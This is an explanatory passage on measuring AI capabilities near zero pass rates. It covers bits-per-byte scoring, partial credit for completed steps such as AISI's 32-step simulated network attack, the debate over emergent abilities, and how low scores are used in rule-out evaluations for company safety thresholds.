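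Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" One model starts its answer with "Can" with probability 1/64 and then adds "berra" with probability 1/4, so the probability of "Canberra" is 1/256, or 8 bits. The word has 8 bytes, so the model scores 1.0 bits per byte. A weaker model gives the word a probability of 1/65,536, or 16 bits, and scores 2.0. If both models usually answer "Sydney", an ordinary test would give both zero. PassUntil with r = 1 would need an average of 256 attempts for the first model and 65,536 for the second. Computing bits per byte takes one pass through the text for each model.

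The measure also works for answers that no practical amount of sampling would reproduce. At 0.8 bits per byte, a 500-byte solution to a programming problem has a probability of about 1 in 10^120. A model that improves to 0.7 still has almost no chance of writing that exact text, but the improvement is easy to measure.

The model's pass rate may be higher than 1 in 10^120, because many other programs may solve the same problem and bits per byte counts only the reference solution. Hu and colleagues give this as one reason why a tester can't work out a pass rate from these probabilities alone, but they did use the probabilities as a supplement. On questions with enough successes, they estimated how pass rates varied with the probability of the right answer, then used this relation to predict pass rates on questions with too few successes. The relation was not one-to-one, even on questions with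 measured pass rates.

Bits per byte also ignores how likely the wrong answers are. Suppose further training raises the probability of "Canberra" from 1/65,536 to 1/256 and that of "Sydney" from 1/1,000 to 1/2. The score improves from 2.0 to 1.0, even though the wrong answer has also become much more likely. The model may have learned only that the answer is an Australian city. On longer answers, a model can improve its score by learning the style of the reference solutions.

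### How Olmo 3 used bits per byte

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, used the measure to choose training data for the language models described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Training a full-size model for every idea would have cost too much, so the team compared the options on small models. But models that small often do no better than chance on mathematics, programming and multiple-choice tests.

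The team therefore built two test suites. The Base Main suite was for the final models and uses ordinary scores, such as the share of correct answers. The Base Easy suite was mainly for models with fewer than a billion parameters. "Easy" refers to the scoring, because the questions come unchanged from the Main suite. The Easy suite includes only the tasks that have a correct label or a human-written answer, and it measures the bits per byte of that answer.

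Ettinger and colleagues checked that the suites worked over the right range by running them on 25 small models from the earlier OLMo 2 project and 70 open-weight models from outside the institute. The models' training runs ranged from 10^18 to 10^25 arithmetic operations. In every family of tasks, the Easy suite distinguished between models the size of those in the small experiments, and the Main suite still left room for the largest models to improve.

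The main decision that the Easy suite served was how much of each kind of text to use for training:

1. The team trained many models with 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens with a different mix of sources. As a rule of thumb, they trained five models for every source or topic in the mix.
2. They scored each model on the Base Easy suite.
3. For each task, they fitted a formula that predicts bits per byte from the proportions in the mix.
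4. They searched for the mix with the lowest predicted average, without repeating any source more than about four to seven times.

The result shaped a training set of 5.9 trillion tokens. For example, the source collection contained 34.1 billion tokens of web pages about mathematics, and the final mix used 152 billion, so each page appeared about four and a half times on average. Ettinger and colleagues report that a model trained on the optimised mix did better on downstream tests than one trained on the sources in their natural proportions.

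A 30-million-parameter model would solve almost none of the mathematics or programming problems, so the ordinary scores would have given the search almost no information. But choosing a mix requires only that a small improvement in bits per byte indicate a better mix, even if nobody knows how many solved problems a given score corresponds to. A tester who wants to know how capable one weak model is does need to know that.

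### Do rankings of small models hold for larger ones?

These small experiments are useful only if the better option at a small size is still better at a large one. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Signal and Noise* with 25 collections of training data, each used to train one model with 150 million parameters and another with a billion. For each of the 300 possible pairs of collections, they checked whether the same collection was better at both sizes. Random rankings would match on half of the pairs.

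Switching from the usual score to bits per byte increased the agreement on most tests:

| Test | Agreement with the usual score | Agreement with bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (hard mathematics) | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| HellaSwag (endings to short texts) | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 59.7% | 61.7% |
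| PIQA (everyday physics) | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| Average score on 30 tests | 77.0% | 83.7% |

The largest gains were on mathematics and programming, where small models solve very little. Heineman and colleagues explain this with a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the average score. The noise is how much a model's score varies across the last versions saved during its training, also relative to the average. On Minerva MATH, the ratio was 1.9 with the usual score and 88.6 with bits per byte.

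They also used small models to predict the score of a 13-billion-parameter model. Using bits per byte instead of the ordinary scores reduced the prediction error on 73% of the tests. The error fell from 2.3% to 0.4% for the 30-test average and from 38.6% to 5.9% for GSM8K, but it rose from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD and from 3.5% to 18.6% on Jeopardy, a set of quiz questions. The models can already answer some of the questions on SQuAD and Jeopardy, so the ordinary scores were above the floor and there was less to gain from replacing them.

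Heineman and colleagues' definition of agreement uses the same score at both model sizes. The 90% for Minerva MATH therefore appears to measure how well bits per byte on small models predicts bits per byte on larger ones, not how well it predicts which larger model solves more problems. The usual score may also do badly here because the billion-parameter models solve so few problems that their ranking is mostly noise. A direct test would compare bits per byte on small models with the number of problems solved by models large enough to solve many of them.

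The method also has practical limits. It requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their strongest models. It works better for models that answer directly than for models that reason at length first, because the probability of an immediate answer is weak evidence of what the model would write after reasoning. And it requires a reference answer, which a task such as operating a computer for several hours may not have.

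### Credit for completed steps

For longer tasks, testers can count the parts that a system completes. ProgramBench's count of nearly solved tasks was a simple version of this.

Suppose a task has ten steps, a system has the same chance q of completing each, and the attempt ends at the first failure. The system then completes the task with probability q^10 and completes q + q² + … + q^10 steps on average.

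| Chance per step | Chance of completing the task | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 35% | 5.9 |
| 99% | 90% | 9.5 |

If a system's success rate on each step of a ten-step task rose from 50% to 70%, it would still usually fail all 20 attempts, but the average number of steps it completed before failing would more than double. At 50%, 20 attempts give an average of 1.0 steps, with a standard error of about 0.3, while one full success would take about 1,000 attempts. But step counts have a floor too, because a system that never completes the first step scores zero.

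Someone has to decide what counts as a step. *DataClawBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that analyse financial data, marks intermediate results along a reference solution. A language model judges whether the system obtained each result, usually to within 1%. If the system reaches a later result correctly, the judge can credit the earlier ones that it depends on. If the final answer is wrong, the earliest missing result shows where the attempt went wrong. A system can also earn credit by a different valid route. The score depends on the judge distinguishing the right value in the right context from an identical number that came from something else.

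### A 32-step test network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts completed steps in "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's computer network. The test has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete runs. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never completed all 32.

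Until then, a score based only on complete runs would have been zero for every model. Even afterwards, it would have been weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6. If the two were equally likely to finish, and three of their 20 runs succeeded, all three would come from Mythos Preview about 11% of the time. The six-step difference between their averages provides evidence beyond the completion count.

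Repeated sampling would be a very expensive alternative. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the cost of one full-length run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85. At a success rate of 1 in 5,000, getting two successes would take about 10,000 runs and cost about $850,000.

Newer models have moved further from the floor. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The July post used step counts to compare models that anyone can download. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 on average, then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier.

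Step counts also depend on how long the test lets a system continue. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run and found that models kept making progress as they used more. Some of the older models stopped at 10 million tokens and might have completed more steps with 100 million. AISI therefore plots the average number of steps against the number of tokens used, which lets readers compare models at the same token count.

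### When the early steps are not the hard ones

Completing 16 steps out of 32 can be read as halfway to success if every step is equally hard, and the ten-step formula gives a way to check whether they are. In a chain of 32 equally hard steps, an average of 16 requires about a 95.3% chance of passing each step, which implies that 22% of runs finish. An average of 22 implies that 46% finish. Opus 4.6, which averaged 16, finished 0 of 10 runs, and the first version of Mythos Preview, which averaged 22, finished 3 of 10. Both results are lower than predicted, as they would be if some later steps were harder, but ten runs per model are too few to establish this.

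Unequal steps can even reverse a ranking. Suppose one system has a 90% chance at each of ten steps. Another has a 95% chance at the first nine and a 0.1% chance at the last:

| | Average steps completed | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% at every step | 5.9 | 35% |
| 95% at nine steps, 0.1% at the last | 7.0 | 0.06% |

The second system gets further on average but almost never finishes. If a developer raised its chance of passing each of the first nine steps to 99%, its average would rise to about 8.6 steps, but it would still finish less than 0.1% of the time.

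Hu and colleagues assume that the success rate on each step follows their formula and that a task succeeds only if every step does. Under these assumptions, they prove that models improve quickly at first as they grow, because the easy steps become reliable, and more slowly later, when the hardest steps limit the result. A trend in step counts among weak models may therefore mostly reflect progress on the easy steps, and extending it could make success look closer than it is.

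A hard early step causes the opposite problem, because it hides whatever the system could do later. AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", tests attacks on industrial control systems. The first version of Mythos Preview couldn't finish it because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections. AISI points out that this result doesn't necessarily mean the model was bad at the industrial part. The newer version finished 3 of 10 attempts.

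A stall also doesn't show which ability is missing. In its July comparison, AISI says that a model may stop because it lacks the technical skill for one step, or because it can't keep planning and working over a long task. A developer could fix the first problem by improving the model's knowledge of one subject, while the second would affect every long task.

### Starting runs at later stages

A tester can examine the later steps by setting up the situation that a successful system would have reached and starting new runs from there. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) examines an example from a 2024 study by Phuong and colleagues, who divided a task called "Implement paper" into four stages and ran two of Google's Gemini models ten times from the start of each stage. Both models failed all 40 of their unguided runs.

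Phuong and colleagues assumed that, before testing, all pass rates were equally likely at each stage and that the stages were independent. After 0 passes in 10 runs, the mean estimate of a stage's pass rate is 1/12. The estimate for passing all four stages in a row is (1/12)^4, or about 1 in 21,000, and the upper end of their one-sided 97.5% interval was just under 1 in 2,700. If the same 40 runs had all been failed attempts at the full task, the same kind of interval would have reached about 9%.

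Most of this difference comes from the assumption of independence. If one cause, such as a command format that the models couldn't follow, produced the failures at every stage, multiplying four small numbers counts the same problem four times. Fixing that cause could raise all four pass rates together. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* also notes that the interval describes plausible pass rates given the starting assumption, and doesn't guarantee how often the method would be wrong for a particular true rate.

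Prepared starting points may also differ from the situations a system would reach on its own. A system that has done the earlier work might have useful notes, or have left errors that make the next stage harder. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites 2024 work by Højmark and colleagues, who found that estimates built from separate stages can be lower than the success rate on the whole task.

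## Does a flat line of failures mean that an ability is absent?

Scores on finer measures can improve for a long time while the pass rate stays at zero. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about what this means for small language models that fail a task larger ones can do. Some think the small models lack the ability and larger ones acquire it. Others think the small models have some of the ability, but too little to score above the test's floor.

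### Curves that stay at the floor and then rise

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger models do. On a graph of score against model size, scores stay near chance for the small models and then rise well above it. Extending the flat part of the line would not have predicted the rise.

One of their examples, a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, has a zero floor. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion.

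Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Random guessing scores 50% on average. Even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than that when given one worked example. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model with a different design. But Google's PaLM, a larger model of the same general kind, later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters, so the flat line did not mean that the design had to change.

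### Can the scoring rule produce the jump?

Wei and colleagues recognised that a strict scoring rule could hide gradual progress. They found that, on six of the tasks, small models assigned more probability to the right answers as model size increased, even while their scores stayed at the floor. They still thought this explanation was incomplete, because some jumps occurred on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice.

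Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring explains many of the reported jumps. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets all of an L-token answer right with probability of roughly p^L, as in the ten-step example. A steady rise in p then appears in the scores as a long flat stretch followed by a jump.

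Some early results on three-digit addition show how much this can explain. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the dispute, give the scores that Ganguli and colleagues reported in 2022. The last column is the cube root of each score, which is the chance of getting one digit right if every answer has three digits and the errors are independent:

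| Parameters | Correct sums | Implied chance per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The share of correct sums rises by about 6 percentage points per doubling of model size between the first two models, and by about 19 points per doubling after that. The chance of getting each digit right rises by about 19 points per doubling at first and 13 points later. Progress therefore seems to speed up suddenly only when it is measured by whole sums.

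Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. On the longer answers, accuracy was flat across the small models and then rose sharply. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token changes, additions and deletions needed to correct the answer. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

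They also kept accuracy as the score and generated more test questions. On the larger test, every model scored above chance, including the smallest, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts. Some of the apparent zeros were therefore small positive pass rates that a shorter test had missed. For example, a model that gets each of five tokens right 30% of the time solves 0.24% of the questions. It would score zero on a 100-question test 78% of the time, and would need about 1,230 questions for a 95% chance of at least one success.

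Berti and colleagues have two objections. The first is that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and an answer of 2,724 is wrong by 7,000 but counts as only one error. This is a fair criticism of edit distance as a measure of skill, but it doesn't affect the result from the larger test, which used ordinary accuracy. The second is that the graph for the larger test has a logarithmic axis, which makes a large rise, from under 10% to nearly 100%, look smooth. But that test was meant to show that the small models scored above zero, and a logarithmic axis is the right choice for that.

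But a score above chance doesn't prove that a small model can add. Suppose a model always produces the right number of digits and the correct first and last digits, but fills in the two between them at random. It would get 1 in 100 four-digit answers right, while picking at random from all the possible sums of two four-digit numbers would succeed about once in 18,000 tries. The model would score far above chance without a working method for the middle digits.

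### Jumps on multiple-choice questions

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench appeared under just two scoring rules. Exact match requires the whole answer to be right, and the other rule gives credit for a multiple-choice question only if the model puts the most probability on the right option. This is their reply to Wei and colleagues' point about classification, since a single choice can also be scored as all-or-nothing.

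They then rescored several LaMDA results with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score uses all the probabilities that the model gives to the options. It adds up the squared differences between each option's probability and its true value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so a lower score is better.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that a Brier score can improve when a model has learned nothing about the questions. On a test with four options that are equally often correct, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% has half that score, 0.75, although it also ignores the question. Du and colleagues therefore treat 0.75 as the floor for such a test, and count only scores below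 it as progress.

Du and colleagues apply the same argument to the LaMDA results. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat the guessing level on the four tasks shown, and all of the smaller models' smooth improvement occurred at or below that level.

The same criticism applies to measuring only the probability of the right answer, as the "Canberra" example showed. In a multiple-choice test, that probability can rise from 1% to 24% just because the model has learned to answer with one of the letters A to D.

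Schaeffer later reached a similar conclusion with other colleagues. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) finds that predicting a multiple-choice score requires predicting the probabilities of the specific wrong options as well as the right one. So both sides now agree that a rising probability for the right answer is not enough to predict the score.

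### Tasks that stay at chance until the loss falls

Du and colleagues also tested whether floors remain under continuous scores. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested saved versions on 12 tasks. They compared the versions by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of its training text. At a loss of 2.2, the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gives to the correct next token is about 11%.

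On eight of the tasks, scores improved from the start of training. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam test C-Eval, the school mathematics test GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), all three models stayed at the floor until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. Models of different sizes scored about the same at the same loss.

The floor on MMLU is well measured because the test has 14,042 questions. If the questions are independent, a score of exactly 25% would mean that the model probably knows the answers to fewer than 1% of them. Du and colleagues also used two continuous scores on MMLU and C-Eval. Until the loss fell to about 2.2, the probability of the right option was no higher than chance, and the Brier score was no better than 0.75, which is the chance level for four options. If the scoring rule were hiding smooth progress, these scores should have shown it,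 so the result is good evidence against that as a general explanation.

The result for GSM8K is weaker. Du and colleagues scored only whether the final answer was right, so p^L could still explain that flat line. Small models' bits per byte on GSM8K also help predict which training data will work better for larger models, so something relevant to the test improves while the small models still solve very few problems.

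The models may have known the answers to MMLU questions but been unable to match them to letters. Scores on the reading test RACE, which is also multiple-choice with worked examples in the prompt, improved from the beginning, which suggests that the format is not the whole problem. Du and colleagues think the results differ because MMLU questions are harder. But RACE supplies a passage that contains the answer, which might make it easier to match options to letters than on an exam question.

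Testers can't use the figure of 2.2 as a general threshold. Du and colleagues warn that losses are not comparable between models that were trained on different text or that split text into tokens differently. Berti and colleagues also cite work by Elhady and colleagues (2025), in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly on the tasks of interest. A tester who knows only a new model's loss therefore can't tell whether the model has passed the point where MMLU scores start to rise.

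### Training the same model many times

Most graphs of emergent abilities show only one model at each size, because training large models is expensive. But two models with the same design and data can turn out differently if they are trained with different random seeds, which set the network's initial values and the order of the training data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by training small networks hundreds of times.

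In one experiment, researchers trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each network size. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly failed and a group that did well. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success.

Suppose 30% of training runs succeed at one model size and 70% at the next. A researcher who trains one model at each size will see a failure followed by a success 49% of the time, two failures 21% of the time, two successes 21% of the time, and a success followed by a failure 9% of the time, even though the underlying change is the same in all four cases.

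Successful and failed runs still formed two distinct groups when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score based on the model's worst token in each answer. So the difference between them was real, even though the chance of success changed smoothly.

They found a similar split on MMLU. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random values. They then trained 80 copies on each of several mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies scored near 0%. With 10%, some scored near 0% and others at 25% or above. With more than 20%, all of them scored around 25% or higher.

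These copies scored near 0% on a four-option test, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they didn't answer in the required format. A copy that moves from 0% to 25% has learned to give a valid option, but may not know any of the answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a format can be learned suddenly than that knowledge can. Rebuilding part of a trained model may also differ from training one from scratch.

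A model can score zero by learning a wrong rule and applying it consistently. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler rule based on word order. On the test sentences, the correct rule gives 100% and the simpler one gives 0%. Most of the six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%, while most three-layer networks scored about 70%. The networks at 0% were reliably applying the word-order rule, unlike those at about 70%, which followed neither rule reliably.

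Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside models when an ability appears. They used the Pythia models, which have many saved versions from training, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model saw a string of text followed by the same string without its last character, and had to supply the missing character. At the two largest sizes, all ten models learned the task, but some of the smaller models never did. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved version and the next.

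The jump coincided with a change in the attention heads, the parts of the network that control which earlier tokens it draws on. To test whether this change caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues took the version of the network saved just before the jump and replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from the version saved just after. This recovered most of the gain. The rest of the earlier network could already do its part of the task when given the right attention patterns.

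This is strong evidence that a specific missing part was holding the model back at that point. It is weaker evidence about earlier stages, because the patterns were transferred back by only one saved version, usually 1,000 training steps. Some progress before the jump could also be hidden, since a rise in probability from one in a million to one in a thousand would look flat on a graph with a linear scale.

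Other recent results are mixed. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. How well models learned the biographies changed sharply at a certain model size and at a certain share of biographies, even when measured by loss. Berti and colleagues also describe a study by Sun and Wang (2025), who analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones and found no sharp jump on any of them. This doesn't rule out jumps in individual models, because averaging over thousands of models gives a smooth curve if they acquire an ability at different sizes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI systems, concludes that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps but not all.

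### Three claims about a missing ability

People who say that a model "can't do" a task may mean one of three things, each of which needs different evidence: its pass rate is exactly zero, its pass rate is too small to observe, or it has some but not all of the necessary skills.

No number of failures can show that a model's pass rate is exactly zero, because failures only lower the upper bound on that rate. The rate is also nearly always above zero for a language model that samples from all its possible next tokens. Each token has some probability, however small, so any answer short enough for the model to write has some chance of appearing. Even a model that picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce a given five-token answer about once in 3 × 10^23 attempts.

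An exact zero usually comes from a faulty harness or from the tester's settings. For example, if the tester has turned off random sampling, the model always writes its most likely token, so a model that gives the right token a probability of 49% and a wrong one 51% will fail every time. Testers can therefore look for the cause of an exact zero by checking the harness and the settings.

A related claim is that no model of a certain design could learn the task. For example, Wei and colleagues suggest that a task with many sequential steps may require a network with many layers. In Zhao and colleagues' addition experiment, one-layer networks never learned to add longer numbers, however wide the networks were, although they were perfect on the lengths they had trained on. The sample for testing such a claim consists of training runs. The 95% upper bound on the share of runs that would succeed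 is 1.5% if all of 200 runs fail and 26% if all of ten fail, and a single failed model is very little evidence for the claim.

**The pass rate is too small to observe.** The best evidence for this is a success in a larger sample. Schaeffer and colleagues found such successes in GPT-3's arithmetic, and PassUntil looks for them. If a large sample is impractical, easier versions of the task can provide an estimate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a pass as a hidden continuous score exceeding a threshold. If that score varies between attempts along a normal curve, a model whose average is two standard deviations below the threshold passes 2.3% of the time, and one whose average is four below passes about 3 times in 100,000. Steady progress in the hidden score would eventually make either pass rate large.

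The tester should check any such estimate against results. Suppose a model gets each token right 40% of the time on short sums. It should solve about 1% of the sums with five-token answers. If it is given 1,000 of them and fails them all, the estimate is almost certainly wrong, because a model with that pass rate would fail all 1,000 only about once in 30,000 such tests. Either the errors are not independent or the longer sums require something that the shorter ones don't.

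**The model has a component skill but can't do the whole task.** To support this claim, a tester has to test the component separately, then supply whatever seems to be missing and see if the model succeeds. Baherwani and colleagues did this inside the network with attention patterns. A tester who can see only the model's answers could supply a worked example of the answer format or the result of a difficult step. If the model then succeeds, it can do the rest of the task.

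The pattern of successes can also help distinguish a rare ability from a missing skill. Suppose a model solves 1% of four-digit sums. If its successes are spread over all kinds of sums, it may have a weak version of the whole skill. If nearly all the sums it solves require no carrying, it probably can't carry. More training might help in either case, but in the second, practice on sums without carrying would not teach the model to carry.

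Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argued in 2025 that researchers can't tell from the shape of a score curve whether an ability is emergent, and that they must identify an internal mechanism that explains it. Berti and colleagues adopt this standard. They report that researchers have begun to find such mechanisms for a few abilities, but that most of the 137 emergent abilities Wei and colleagues listed have not been tested this way.

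## Can a low score show that a system is below a safety threshold?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have rules that tie stronger safeguards to a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could, for example, help someone make a new kind of weapon. Before releasing a model, the company has to decide whether it is below that level. The company can't wait for a larger model before explaining flat scores, as researchers who study emergent abilities can. Low test scores are often part of the argument that a model is below the threshold, and a test used this way is called a rule-out evaluation.

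### Which failures count

The argument that a low score shows that a system is below a safety threshold needs two premises. The first is that nobody can carry out the dangerous activity without being able to do a certain task, and the second is that the system can't do that task. Failed attempts support only the second premise, so the first needs its own evidence.

Suppose the threshold is the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. A system that fails at a harder task, such as breaking into a much better defended network, may still be above the threshold. A system that can't write a working program is below the threshold if every way into the network requires writing one. A system that can write programs may still be far below the threshold, since the attack needs other skills too.

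| Task | The system fails | The system passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harder than the dangerous activity | Could be above or below | Above the threshold, if the task includes the activity |
| Easier, and the activity is impossible without it | Below the threshold | Could be above or below |
| Easier, but an attacker could avoid it | Could be above or below | Could be above or below |

A low score on easy tasks suggests that a system would also fail harder ones, but a high score doesn't show that it could do them. For example, GPT-2's low score on METR's one-step SWAA tasks is good evidence that it couldn't do the longer HCAST tasks, whereas GPT-3.5 did well on SWAA and still failed nearly all of HCAST.

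It is hard to prove that a task is necessary. Testers usually list the steps a human expert would take, but an AI system might skip one by trying thousands of options quickly or by using a tool that does the step for it.

### How close the questions should be to the threshold

In the Rasch model, put the threshold at an ability of 0. A system exactly at the threshold then passes an item of difficulty 0 half the time. The last column of this table gives the number of straight failures that such a system would produce less than 5% of the time:

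| Item difficulty | Pass rate at the threshold | Information at the threshold | Straight failures needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 1 |
| −2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 2 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 5 |
| +2 | 11.9% | 0.105 | 24 |
| +4 | 1.8% | 0.018 | 166 |

Failures on very hard items are weak evidence that a system is below the threshold. A system at the threshold would fail all items in a set of 20 at difficulty +4 about 70% of the time.

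As the table suggests, easy items work well for a system far below the threshold. The 20 items at −4 that separated systems A and B also show that both are far below 0, as long as the easy items measure the ability that the dangerous activity requires. In practice, failing a single easy item is not enough evidence, because strong systems sometimes fail easy tasks for unrelated reasons. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, failed a few of METR's tasks that take people under 15 minutes.

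A system just below the threshold is hard to identify with easy items because it passes nearly all of them. An item at difficulty −4 carries about one fourteenth as much information at the threshold as an item at difficulty 0. Suppose the system's true ability is −1. It passes 95.3% of the items at −4, and a system at the threshold passes 98.2%, so the two records look almost the same. On items at 0, the pass rates are 26.9% and 50%. To have an 80% chance of showing that this system is below the threshold, with a 5% risk of wrongly concluding the same about a system at the threshold, a tester needs about 27 items at difficulty 0 or about 180 at −4.

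A developer that adds easy questions to a test to get its scores off the floor will be better able to rank its small models, but will learn very little about whether its largest model is safe to release.

### When one success in a hundred is enough

After 300 failures in 300 attempts, the 95% upper bound on the pass rate is just under 1%. That sounds safe, but a user who can try many times doesn't need a high pass rate. At a pass rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

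1 − 0.99^100 = 63%.

The true rate is probably lower than the bound. But if all pass rates were equally likely before the test, the chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts is still 1 − 301/401, or about 25%, even after 300 attempts with no successes.

How many failures would be reassuring? Suppose the tester wants to be 95% confident that m attempts by an attacker have at most a 5% chance of producing a success. The pass rate p must then be low enough that (1 − p)^m is at least 0.95. The tester's bound after n failures comes from (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Combining the two gives

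n / m = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.

The tester has to run about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker, and all of them must fail. If the attacker makes 100 attempts, the tester needs about 5,800.

This reasoning applies when attempts are cheap and success is easy to recognise. Some computer attacks fit well, because software can check whether an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a security flaw) gives access. AISI put the cost of one full run of its simulated network attack with Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, so 100 runs would cost about $8,500.

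Repeated attempts don't make up for a low success rate when a failed attempt alerts the defenders, who can then close the way in. The same is true when the user can't recognise a success. A model that produces one workable laboratory plan in a hundred is little help to someone who can't tell which one it is and would need months to try each. The attempts must also be independent. If a 1% success rate means that the system always breaks into one network in a hundred and never into the others, repeating an attack on one of the others achieves nothing, although an attacker who doesn't mind which network it is could still try 100 of them.

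### How current frameworks use low scores

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for each kind of risk, High and Critical. OpenAI writes a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews it. In cybersecurity, according to OpenAI, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, without human help.
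- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Because either condition is enough, a rule-out has to show that the model meets neither of them.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), one of the safety documents that companies publish with new models, contains an argument of this kind. In July, OpenAI judged all three GPT-5.6 models to be High but not Critical in cybersecurity. The two stronger ones, Sol and Terra, could find flaws and write pieces of exploits, but they couldn't carry out complete attacks on well-protected targets by themselves. Complete attacks are a good choice of task because they are almost the same as the second condition, so there is no need to argue that some easier skill is indispensable. The models' ability to write pieces of exploits leaves less of a margin on the first condition.

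Four months later, OpenAI was making this argument in fewer areas. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses separate biology tests for the High and Critical thresholds, which is sensible because easy items give little information about a higher threshold. Both GPT-6.2 models met the High threshold in biology and chemistry and the Critical one in cybersecurity, according to results quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Only Astra, the stronger model, met the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Scores on the Critical-level biology tests rose slightly. Mowshowitz doubts that the models are Critical in biology but isn't confident that they aren't.

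Good questions at that level are scarce. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, an exploratory OpenAI test in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The experiments were unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training, but OpenAI had only 21 results, from seven academics. If each prediction were scored as right or wrong, a score of 50% on 21 independent items would have a standard error of 11 percentage points.

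Anthropic relies more on comparison with its earlier models. Its chemical and biological thresholds are CB-1, which concerns making known weapons, and CB-2, which concerns new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, because it differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and hadn't improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in the older model. In May, the *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) likewise concluded that the model didn't advance beyond the most capable one Anthropic already had.

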